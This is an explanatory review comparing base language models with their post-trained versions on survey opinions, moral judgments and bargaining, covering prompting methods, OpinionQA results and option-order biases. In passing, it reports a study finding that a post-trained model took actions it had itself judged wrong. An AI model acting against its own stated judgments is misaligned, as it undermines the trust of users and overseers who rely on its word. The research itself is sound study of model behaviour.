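# Opinions, moral judgments and social behaviour of base language models compared with their post-trained versions

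## What is a base model, and how does one ask it for an opinion or a choice?

A base language model is a neural network trained only to continue text. The chat assistants most people know start as base models, which developers then train further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Both kinds of model show patterns in their answers to survey questions, moral dilemmas and bargaining games, and many of these patterns resemble those in human answers. Researchers compare the two kinds to find out whether the patterns are already present after training on web pages and books, or appear only when a developer turns the model into an assistant. The comparison depends on what each stage of training rewards and on how researchers get answers from a base model, which has not been trained to answer questions.

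### From predicting text to acting as an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, software cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. In symbols, it minimizes the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. Web pages usually make up a large part of the text, alongside textbooks, academic papers, code and synthetic text (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025, *Position*). Some developers add a last stage called midtraining, on a smaller, higher-quality selection of text. The open model family Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for midtraining (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Both stages reward only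 likelihood, regardless of whether a continuation is true or polite, so if angry letters to the editor often follow a certain kind of opening, a good base model gives them a high probability after that opening.

The next stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on instructions paired with written answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but only the answer's tokens count towards its score. Each pair is placed in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. SFT therefore trains the model to produce text that resembles the answers in the dataset, including their tone and any stance they take.

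Preference optimization works with two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The preferences come from human raters or from another model that stands in for them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which predicts with a single score how much the raters would like an answer. They then adjust the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, normally the model as SFT left it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. For a prompt x with preferred answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the quantity to minimize, which in this notation is:

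−log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen reference model, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly a given shift in probability affects the loss. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. Preference optimization thus rewards answers for being preferred to an alternative.

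Post-training is everything done after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant, and the result is called a post-trained model. The steps vary between models. Olmo 3 Instruct, for example, goes through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which in its simplest form rewards answers that a program verifies as correct.

### Putting the question

Asking an assistant is easy. The question goes into the user's turn of the chat template, with an instruction such as "reply with only the letter", and the answer comes after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A base model has no such convention. Give it the bare question "Should cities charge drivers to enter the centre?" and it may well continue with a second question, as in a list of essay topics, or with the opening paragraph of a newspaper column. The researcher has to write the beginning of a document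 in which an answer would naturally come next:

> Transport survey. Each respondent chose one option.
>
> Question: Should cities charge drivers to enter the centre?
>
> A. Yes, at all hours
>
> B. Yes, at busy hours
>
> C. No, except for lorries
>
> D. No, never
>
> Answer:

After that last word an option letter is a likely next token. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the character that chat models adopt by default, instead gives base models the opening of a self-description to complete. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, end their prompts with an unfinished piece of structured data, a field named "decision" with its value missing, so that only a decision word fits. When they replaced these prompts with ordinary prose, base models put so little probability on the decision words that the results were unusable.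 Adding a worked example to the prompt is a common remedy, but it can bias the answers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that a sample reading "Answer: C" led the chat model Llama2-70b-Chat to favour C on about 85% of survey questions, against 32% under a plain instruction to begin with a letter.

Chan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a base model that continues "Answer:" with a letter may be reproducing something like a textbook page that prints a wrong answer and then explains the mistake, rather than attempting to answer the question. They found passages of deliberately wrong reasoning in a public pretraining corpus. Their objection is aimed at research on logical reasoning, where answers are right or wrong. It has less force for opinion surveys, because there is no correct option and the researcher wants to know the spread of likely answers.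 But it is still unclear whose answer the letter represents, since the model is in effect estimating what such a document would contain, including what sort of person fills in such forms.

In this field, a model's "opinion" means a tendency in its output to favour some answers over others across many questions and wordings. Such a tendency does not show whether the model holds views.

### Three ways of reading the answer

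The most common method with base models is the answer-token readout. The researcher runs the model once on the prompt, looks up the probability of each option letter as the next token, and divides each by their sum. Suppose the survey above yields 0.20 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.05 for D. Dividing by their sum, 0.40, gives 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. These figures look like the answers of a population in which half the people chose A. But the readout ignores the 60% of the original probability that lay on other tokens, perhaps a line break or the word "The". A second model that put all its probability on the four letters, in the same proportions, would get an identical result.

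Careful studies therefore require a minimum probability on the decision words. Shapira and colleagues discard a pair of models if either one places, on average, less than 80% of its probability on those words. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which tests whether models choose actions that they have themselves judged wrong, sets the minimum at 50% for prompts without a chat template, and the example above would fall below both minimums.

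*Look at the Text* (2024) explains that ranking the options by probability became standard because models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their free text could not be interpreted. The method suits assistants less well. An assistant may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer, and then the probabilities of the option letters at the first position are a poor guide to the rest of the reply. Wang and colleagues compared the two measures on 414 public-opinion questions. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the most probable option disagreed with the written answer up to 66% of the time, partly because the model refused so often. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the disagreement was as low as 13%. Newer models also show problems with the method. In *Survey Response Generation* (2025), Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues had ten newer open models, all post-trained, predict the survey answers of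 described individuals, and first-token probabilities were not robust to changes in the order or labelling of the options. The method that suits base models best is therefore a poor measure of what an assistant tells its users, which makes it hard to use one method for both.

Sampling text and having a judge classify it avoids the problem. Bhatia and colleagues put 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, to models at successive points in training. They sampled five responses to each question, of up to 256 tokens, and had GPT-4o, a commercial assistant, classify each as supporting, neutral or opposing. For base models, they added the word "Response:" after the question. This method comes closer to what a user would see, but the results also depend on GPT-4o's judgment. The researchers checked 100 of its classifications by hand and found them consistent with their own.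 The lack of a label for off-topic text is a particular problem for base models, because GPT-4o has to assign a rambling continuation to one of the three stances, probably "neutral". If post-training makes a model ramble less but give more neutral answers, the two changes could partly cancel out in the neutral count.

The third method uses the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) feed short moral scenarios to seven base models and the instruction-tuned version of each, and record the activations at the last token in every layer. For each layer, they average the activations over scenarios about one moral concern, such as care or loyalty, subtract the average over contrasting scenarios, and scale the difference to length 1 to get a direction v. For any new text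 with activations h, the product v·h measures how strongly the text registers along that direction. The model doesn't have to answer questions, so its ability to follow a questionnaire's format hardly matters. But a network may represent a distinction that never affects its answers. To test whether it does, researchers add a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes, a technique called steering. *The Assistant Axis* steers the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with a direction taken from their post-trained versions, which moves the base models' self-descriptions towards friendly, helpful human characters. This suggests that some of what looks like an assistant's personality was available before any assistant training.

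### Matched pairs and what they leave mixed

A matched pair is a base model and the post-trained model that developers made from it, tested on the same items. The two models share an architecture and a pretraining run, so neither of these can explain a difference between them. If one compared a base Llama with a Qwen assistant instead, differences in company, corpus and size could also explain the results, alongside post-training. Shapira and colleagues have assembled 120 matched pairs from 23 model families.

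Even in a perfectly matched pair, the base and post-trained models differ in several ways, most obviously in the chat template. Shapira and colleagues tested which model in each pair better predicts human moves in bargaining and other games. When each model used its own format, the base model won 9.7 comparisons for every one the post-trained model won. When both used the same format, the base model still led, but the ratio fell by about half, to 5.0 to 1 in plain text and 5.3 to 1 with the chat template, though the mass filter may admit somewhat different pairs under each format. Plain text can also change the results for chat models. Reblitz-Richardson found that reading a chat model outside its template could reverse the sign of the gap between its judgments and its actions in scenarios with nothing at stake. This happened with two post-training recipes from the Allen Institute for AI,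 the developer of Olmo, but not with Meta's.

Differences in skill at following instructions are harder to remove from the comparison. If a base model spreads its answers evenly over four options, its training texts may contain conflicting views, or it may have failed to connect the letters with the options above them. Requiring a minimum total probability on the answer letters excludes the worst cases, but the base models that pass are plausibly those trained on the most quiz-like text, which makes them the least typical of base models in the older sense.

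Probably the most serious limit in recent work is that pretraining data now contain a good deal of assistant-style text. In the midtraining mix of Olmo 3, 1.1% of the tokens come from an SFT dataset called Tulu 3 and 5.0% from Flan, a collection of tasks rewritten as instructions. About another 8% are synthetic reasoning traces, many of them written by assistants. Ettinger and colleagues left out the chat markers, because models trained on them at this stage printed them constantly and their score on a school-mathematics test fell from 49 to 0. The questions and answers stayed in, separated by blank lines. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, the announcement of a 400-billion-parameter open model, says that most base releases have some instruction data "baked in". The company also published TrueBase, a checkpoint taken after 10 trillion tokens and trained on no instruction data. *FineInstructions*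 (2026) goes further and pretrains small models on documents converted into instructions with answers. These count as base models by definition, even though they were trained on assistant-style text. When a recent base model and its post-trained version agree on some question, the shared answer may therefore not come from ordinary human writing.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version also shows only the effect of one training recipe on that model. Meta's assistant and the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 start from the same Llama 3.1 weights, but Reblitz-Richardson found that Meta's version took actions it had judged wrong, while the test detected no such gap in Tulu 3. A claim about the effect of post-training in general therefore needs evidence from more than one recipe.

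### Which base models researchers can get

Many papers use "base model" for whatever model they had before their own fine-tuning, which causes some confusion. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the base model and reports that it rates its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9 with near certainty. Its explanations tend to open by noting that, as an AI, it has no personal opinions. Because this model has already been trained as an assistant, its answers are not evidence of how a model would answer after pretraining alone.

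True base checkpoints come from a handful of open families, chiefly OLMo, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. OLMo is the most useful because its developers also release the training data and intermediate checkpoints, so one can test the model after SFT, after DPO and at the end. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists such series of checkpoints for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 at sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, along with Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. All were freely downloadable in early October 2026. Even open families do not always release the base model. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model.

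The laboratories behind the strongest models of 2026 rarely publish base checkpoints. Outside researchers can survey the post-trained assistants, but without the base checkpoints they cannot tell which answers the models would have given before post-training. They have to extrapolate from openly released pairs of base and post-trained models, which are mostly far smaller and may have been post-trained very differently.

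## Whose survey answers do base models resemble, and how does post-training change that?

In 2023, outside researchers could still query a few commercial base models because OpenAI and AI21 Labs offered them alongside their assistants. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues used this access in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), the starting point for most later work on this question. They built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew Research Center polls conducted in the United States between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from gun ownership to whether people trust their spouse with money. OpinionQA also includes the respondents' answers and backgrounds, so the researchers could compute each question's opinion distribution (the share of people who chose each option) for the country as a whole and for 60 demographic groups.

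The nine models had between 350 million and 178 billion parameters. Four were base models (OpenAI's ada and davinci, AI21's j1-grande and j1-jumbo), and the other five had received some training on human demonstrations or feedback. The researchers used the answer-token readout, kept the options in Pew's order and treated the option "Refused" separately. On average, the models assigned at least 30% of their probability to the option letters, and the tuned models assigned notably more. This is a looser requirement than the 80% minimum that Shapira and colleagues later set, which would probably have excluded some of the base models.

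### The score and its oddities

The study compares two opinion distributions by their Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the number of options it moves across. Most survey options have an order. If everybody answered "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all", and the distance reflects that. For a set of questions Q, each with N ordered options, the alignment of two distributions is:

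A(D₁, D₂) = (1/|Q|) Σ [ 1 − W(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1) ]

The sum runs over the questions q in Q. Since N − 1 is the largest possible distance, the score lies between 0 and 1. A model's representativeness is its alignment with a population when the prompt contains only the question.

Suppose people split 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 over options A to D, and a model gives each option 0.25. Matching the people's answers requires moving 0.15 from D to C, 0.20 from C to B and 0.15 from B to A. The total is 0.5, so the model scores 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. A model that always chooses A, the most popular answer, scores only 0.67, because 0.3 has to move by one option, 0.2 by two and 0.1 by three, for a total of 1.0. A model that always chooses B scores 0.73. Uniform guessing therefore scores higher than always giving the most popular answer, even though it uses no information about people's opinions, and a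 model close to guessing will score best with whichever group's answers are most evenly spread.

The base models of 2023 may have been close to guessing. Human respondents refused to answer about 1.5% of the time, but davinci put 13.7% of its answer probability on "Refused" and j1-grande put 21.2%. Spreading probability evenly over five options, regardless of their meaning, would put 20% there. OpenAI's most recent tuned model in the study, text-davinci-003, put 2.0% there.

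### Which groups the models resembled

None of the nine models came close to the US public. Each of the 60 groups, including the least typical, resembled the country as a whole more than any model did. For most models, the score was comparable to the agreement between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The tuned OpenAI models did worse than the base models overall, and the ranking of the groups changed as well. Santurkar and colleagues report these scores for two pairs:

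| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 | j1-grande (base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | 0.827 | 0.812 |
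| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 | 0.788 | 0.789 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 | 0.815 | 0.808 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.791 | 0.779 |

The base models were closest to moderates, people with low incomes and little schooling, and Protestants or Catholics. Text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals, the well-off and the highly educated. People usually cite this difference, often as "human feedback makes models liberal", although text-davinci-003's similarity to liberals was lower than davinci's (0.721 against 0.774). Its similarity to every other group in the table was also lower than davinci's, and the drop was smallest for liberals.

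The gaps between groups are also small. Davinci's scores for liberals and for very conservative people differ by 0.002. On a four-option question, a difference of 0.02 corresponds to moving 6% of the answers to the neighbouring option. Davinci was 0.024 closer to the poorest income group than to the richest, and text-davinci-003 was 0.016 closer to the richest. The largest ideological gap in text-davinci-003, between liberals and the very conservative, is 0.060. This is clearly larger than in any base model, but smaller than the drop in the score for moderates from davinci to text-davinci-003 (0.087). When the options were shuffled, the scores changed a little and the ideological gap remained.

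Davinci and text-davinci-003 are not strictly a matched pair. Text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI built on code-davinci-002 rather than davinci, so some of the difference may come from pretraining. The AI21 models are better matched, since j1-grande-v2-beta is the instruction-tuned version of j1-grande, although Santurkar and colleagues warn that j1-grande may already have had some instruction tuning. Between the AI21 models, the very conservative group's score fell by 0.027 and liberals' score rose by 0.002. J1-grande was closer to the very conservative group and the tuned model was closer to liberals, whereas davinci was already marginally closer to liberals. The income and education gaps reversed between OpenAI's two models but only narrowed between AI21's. The researchers describe the tuned AI21 model as behaving much like a base model.

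### One answer per question

Much of text-davinci-003's low score comes from its giving a single option more than 99% of the probability on most questions. The researchers sharpened the human distributions until nearly all the probability was on each group's most common answer, then repeated the comparison on contentious topics. Text-davinci-003 now matched liberals and moderates well. For example, it approved of Joe Biden with 99% probability, whereas Democrats differ among themselves. If it had been compared only with their majority view, the model would have looked highly representative of Democrats. The OpinionQA score therefore combines how much preference training concentrates a model's answers with whose answers they are.

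Santurkar and colleagues tested whether prompts could reduce the mismatch by steering the models towards 22 groups on 500 questions that divide these groups. They gave the group membership as an answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, or as an instruction to pretend to be, say, a Republican. For each question they counted whichever of the three worked best, which overstates how well steering works in practice, because choosing the best one requires knowing the human answers. Most models still improved only modestly, and by about the same amount for every group, so the disparities remained. With steering, the base model davinci scored 0.845 for conservatives and 0.828 for liberals, while the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.748 and 0.773. The base model therefore matched both groups better, including the one that the tuned model already resembled most.

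The models were not consistent across topics either. The study's consistency score is the share of 23 topics on which a model's closest group is also its closest group overall, averaged over attributes such as religion, income and ideology. Scores ran from 0.39 for text-ada-001 to 0.62 for ada, with davinci at 0.56 and text-davinci-003 at 0.58. Even the two most liberal models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were closest to conservatives on religion. Some of this switching is bound to be noise, because the gaps between groups are only one or two hundredths. Still, the inconsistency is a reason not to treat a base model's answers as those of moderates with low incomes, or its post-trained successor's answers as those of liberal graduates.

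### Comparisons between countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) assembled GlobalOpinionQA from 2,203 questions in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answer distribution and each country's, a measure that ignores the order of the answer options. They tested one Anthropic assistant, and its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

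On some questions, the model's answers were not close to those of any country. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of American, 49% of Turkish and 83% of Russian respondents chose the economy. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers towards that country's on average, but sometimes much too far. When asked how someone from Russia would respond, the model gave a probability of 73.9% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians chose. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of speakers of those languages.

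This study did not include a base model, so it cannot show where the resemblance came from. The researchers did vary the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared base and post-trained models, using nine checkpoints built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They took the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that pollsters had asked in all seven countries they studied, and measured how much closer each model's answers were to those of people in the United States than to those of people in the other six.

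Llama 2's answers resembled those of Americans more than those of Jordanians by 0.3 percentage points in the base model and 4.5 in the chat version. For China, the gap was 1.4 points before post-training and 3.1 afterwards. For Nigeria, it was −2.5 in the base model, whose answers were therefore closer to those of Nigerians than to those of Americans, and 3.5 in the chat version. The gaps for Germany and Australia did not change significantly. The other models followed similar trends, and in all of them post-training made the answers closer to those of Americans than to those of Nigerians. As with the American groups, the shift is consistent in direction and amounts to a few percentage points. This is compatible with the null finding of Durmus and colleagues if most of the shift happens early in post-training, before the amounts of RLHF that they compared.

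*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) also ran GlobalOpinionQA on models before and after alignment. Before alignment, the models' answer distributions were closer to the human ones and less concentrated on one or two options. Base models may therefore have matched every country better simply because their answers were more spread out, and this could partly explain Nigeria's lead.

More recent cross-national work mostly tests post-trained assistants. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the answers of DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, were about equally similar to those of the six countries it resembled most, as though it were giving an average of their answers. China was among the six countries it resembled least, so a developer's nationality is evidently a poor guide to whose answers its model gives. *People Are Not Just Their Countries*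 (2026) compared ten models with European survey respondents. Average agreement ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, but mostly the same groups scored above or below each model's average. This pattern could come from training on much of the same web text or from similar post-training.

### Whose preferences post-training passes on

Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the people who wrote and rated answers for training are one source of the shift they found. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of its tuned models, describes these workers as mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated, which fits the groups that the tuned models resembled. But the researchers note that OpenAI has not disclosed the workers or data behind its production models, so the match does not show that the models' opinions came from the workers.

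The researchers' own age figures fit the idea less well. Almost nobody over 65 took part in the rating, and they connect this with that group's low scores. If the raters' youth had shaped the answers, one would expect post-training to widen the age gap, but the gap is larger in the base model. Davinci's score was 0.025 lower for people over 65 than for those under 30, while for text-davinci-003 the difference was 0.002.

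Ryan and colleagues found that Starling, a chat model built on Mistral, did not adopt the strong country preferences of the reward model used to train it. They gave the reward model 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and ranked 181 countries by the reward for naming each one. For the countries that Gallup had asked Americans to rate in 2017, this ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with American opinion. Yet Starling's ranking stayed close to its base model's and had little in common with the reward model's. The researchers conclude that a model keeps its pretrained preferences on subjects that the post-training prompts don't cover.

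Where the prompts do cover the subject, a small imbalance in the training answers can have a large effect. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, post-trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) on OpinionQA answers. They kept the questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers, and reworded each question 25 times. Then they built eleven training sets, raising the share of answers from one group from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They measured how often each trained model's answers matched that group, leaving out answers that matched neither group.

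On questions covered in training, this share was more lopsided than in the training set, for every model and every attribute. The same pattern appeared in the full answer distributions, so it did not result from counting only the most probable answer. On questions not covered in training, the answers moved in the same direction but less far, and they changed little more once one group supplied more than about 70% of the examples. When the models reasoned before answering, the shares on covered questions returned close to those in the training set.

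The experiment shows that a pool of raters wouldn't have to be very one-sided to produce a one-sided assistant. It doesn't show that this happened at OpenAI, because Liu and colleagues trained directly on survey answers, which are probably rare in ordinary post-training data.

### Current open models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full 60-group comparison on current matched pairs of base and post-trained models, so the evidence for a shift towards wealthier and better-educated groups still comes largely from 2023 models. The evidence for a political shift is stronger. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gave three matched pairs questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey. The base models scored near the political centre, and the instruction-tuned versions scored near strong Democrats. The base models mixed conservative and liberal positions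 about as much as the median voter or more, while the tuned versions were as uniform as strong partisans. The base models' scores near the centre may therefore reflect scattered answers more than moderate ones.

Among assistants without a public base model, the partisan gap has changed little since text-davinci-003, which scored 0.718 for Democrats and 0.679 for Republicans on OpinionQA. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) applied the original method to a nearly identical set of questions and obtained 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

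The most informative recent test, *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), used free-text answers instead of option letters. The researchers put 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew poll to three matched pairs of base and post-trained models (Qwen3 14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B). The base models continued an interview transcript that broke off after "PARTICIPANT:", while the post-trained models were instructed to answer as a survey participant. The researchers drew 100 answers per question from each model, and a language model assigned them to Pew's options. They did this once without naming a group and once for each of six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and people with high incomes.

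The base models were closer to the human distributions in all 21 comparisons. For the 32B pair, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.443 for the base model and 0.643 for the post-trained one. On OpinionQA's scale, where higher means closer, that is about 0.85 against 0.79. Spreading the answers evenly would have scored 0.81, better than the post-trained model but worse than the base model. On a measure that ignores the order of the options, however, the base models beat an even spread in only 11 of 21 cases. The base and post-trained models also had different prompts, and the judge discarded 13 to 21% of the base models' answers as unusable. Still, the gap was wide and consistent, and there were no option letters to confuse the base models, so this is good evidence that the loss of fit seen in 2023 wasn't limited to OpenAI's early assistants.

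The same data are a partial check on the ideological shift. The base models imitated very liberal and very conservative people about equally well. After post-training, the 32B model's distance was 0.611 for the very liberal and 0.733 for the very conservative, and Qwen3's distances were 0.611 and 1.021. The 7B model showed hardly any difference. However, the models gave these answers in character, and Grief-Albert and colleagues did not measure which group each model resembles when the prompt names no group.

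Post-training also widened the differences between the imitated groups, from about 70% of their real size in the base models' answers to about twice their real size in the post-trained models' answers. The post-trained models' answers were also less accurate about which groups resemble which. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) found something similar in an older pair, Llama 2 70B and its chat version, when comparing their answers on the positions of the two US parties. Where the answers differed, the base model tended to exaggerate the Republican position less.

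Closeness on single questions is a modest standard, because a model could match the level of support for each of two policies and still miss that most supporters of one oppose the other. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested for this using 193 World Values Survey questions and Phi-3, a small post-trained model. They steered the model either with prompts or with adapters trained on the Reddit posts of particular groups. The adapters brought the answer distributions for single questions closer to the human ones, but neither method reproduced the human pattern of correlations between questions. They did not test a base model, and it remains open whether one would do better.

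Post-trained models can still predict what people think. Grief-Albert and colleagues also asked each model to estimate the percentages for a given group, and the post-trained versions were generally more accurate. The 32B assistant's average distance was 0.347, against 0.460 for its base model, and only the 7B pair scored about the same. Claude Opus 4.6, for which no base version is available, did best with 0.267. The 32B assistant could therefore describe the American public considerably better than it could answer like a sample of it. Retraining on survey data may not fully restore a model's ability to answer like such a sample. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trained the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B to reproduce the answer distributions of particular groups, and the chat version then did significantly worse than the base model on a new set of survey questions.

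## How much of the survey result comes from option order, labels and forced choice?

A score that rewards evenly spread answers is misleading if models spread their answers for reasons unrelated to the question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested whether they do. They used 25 multiple-choice questions about personal facts, such as sex, income and health insurance, from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey. The 43 models they tested ranged from GPT-2 to Llama 3 and GPT-4 and had 110 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers read the models' answers from the option letters and compared them with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

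They measured the normalized entropy of each set of answers, −Σ p log p / log k for a question with k options. It is 0 if all the probability is on one option and 1 if the options are equally likely. Among people, it varies widely between questions. For example, respondents split almost evenly on their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Among base models, it hardly varied between questions but rose steadily with model size, which suggested that something other than the content of the questions was producing the answers.

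### The preference for the letter A

The researchers then presented the options in different orders, always keeping the labels A, B, C and so on in alphabetical order. A model that responds only to the meaning of the options would, averaged over all the orders, give every label the same probability. A-bias measures the departure from this:

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

Here P(A) is the probability of label A averaged over the orders. Suppose a model gives label A a probability of 0.7 whatever A stands for. Its answers appear to represent a population that is 70% male if the survey lists "A. Male, B. Female", and 30% male if the options are swapped. Its A-bias is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and its average over the two orders is 50% male.

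All the models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with at most a few billion parameters, which tended to give the same letter every time. Post-trained models had about as much of it as base models. People filling in a written form also favour options near the top, but the models favoured the letter A even when it appeared at a random place in the list. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that "A" benefits from being a common first word in English sentences. When they replaced the label B with I, another common first word, small models favoured I. Labels with more similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, reduced the label preference somewhat, but the models then favoured certain positions more strongly, so there is apparently no neutral set of labels.

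### What is left after averaging

The adjusted response is the average over option orders. The researchers used every possible order for questions with up to six options and at most 5,000 orders for questions with more options, but only up to 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. After adjustment, base models of every size had a normalized entropy of about 1 on almost every question. A model that always answers A, for example, has an entropy of 0 before adjustment and 1 after it. The earlier trend with size therefore came mostly from A-bias getting weaker in larger models.

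A model can produce a near-uniform adjusted response by always choosing A or by giving every option the same probability in every order. Either way, its answers do not depend on what the options mean.

Post-trained models' answers varied more between questions than base models' did, so the content of the questions had some effect. But post-training mostly did not bring the answers closer to the census, and it clearly reduced the distance only in the largest models, those above 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

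That last figure probably understates what GPT-4 had learned. The study measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ r log(r/c), where r is the model's probability for an option and c is the share of people who chose it. This measure heavily penalizes a model for putting noticeable probability on an answer that few people choose. If 95% of people answer "no" and a model gives "no" a probability of 0.75, the model is 20 percentage points from the human share and 25 from an even split. But its divergence is 0.23 from the human distribution and 0.13 from the even split, so the study counts the model as closer to uniform on that question.

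In a second test, which did not depend on this measure, the researchers had models fill in the whole questionnaire one question at a time, with the earlier answers included in the prompt. They generated 100,000 completed forms per model, or 500 for GPT-4, and trained a classifier to tell them apart from real census forms. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time for every model.

### Why even answers resemble particular groups

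Suppose a model gives each answer to a yes-or-no policy question a probability of 0.5. On the alignment score used for OpinionQA, the Pew-based survey dataset, it scores 0.95 with a group that splits 55 to 45 and 0.70 with a group that splits 80 to 20. The second score is the same whether the 80% support or oppose the policy, so this model's score depends only on how evenly the group is split.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that every model appeared closest to the census groups with the most even answers. They repeated the analysis on the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, its international counterpart. Among income, ideology and religious groups in the Pew surveys, the most even answers came from people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that the base models of 2023 seemed to represent best. Among age and marital status groups,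 the least even answers came from people over 65 and widowed people, whom those models represented worst. Every model in the repeated analysis gave answers closer to a uniform distribution than to those of any of the 60 groups.

This account is convincing for base models because it explains why models from different companies resembled the same groups, without assuming anything about who wrote the training text. If it is right, the earlier result mostly reflects how much Americans in each group agree with one another.

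### How far this explains the shift after post-training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the apparent shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups could also be an artefact, but their evidence for this is weaker. They left OpenAI's models out of the Pew rerun because of the cost, so they did not retest the models in which the shift was clearest. Before adjustment, three of the models they did test departed from the pattern, and all three were post-trained (Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models).

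Santurkar and colleagues also repeated the OpinionQA analysis with shuffled options. They drew one random order for each question and used it for every model. This breaks the link between a letter and its usual place on the scale, but it is less thorough than averaging over all orders. For each pair of groups, the table gives the difference between their scores, first with the options in Pew's order and then with them shuffled. A positive number means the model is closer to the group named first.

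| Difference in score | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 | j1-grande (base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus very conservative | 0.002 → −0.010 | 0.060 → 0.069 | −0.019 → −0.012 | 0.010 → −0.022 |
| Income $100,000 or more minus under $30,000 | −0.024 → −0.021 | 0.016 → 0.018 | −0.031 → −0.024 | −0.023 → −0.023 |
| Postgraduate minus less than high school | −0.026 → −0.026 | 0.032 → 0.039 | −0.039 → −0.033 | −0.023 → −0.033 |
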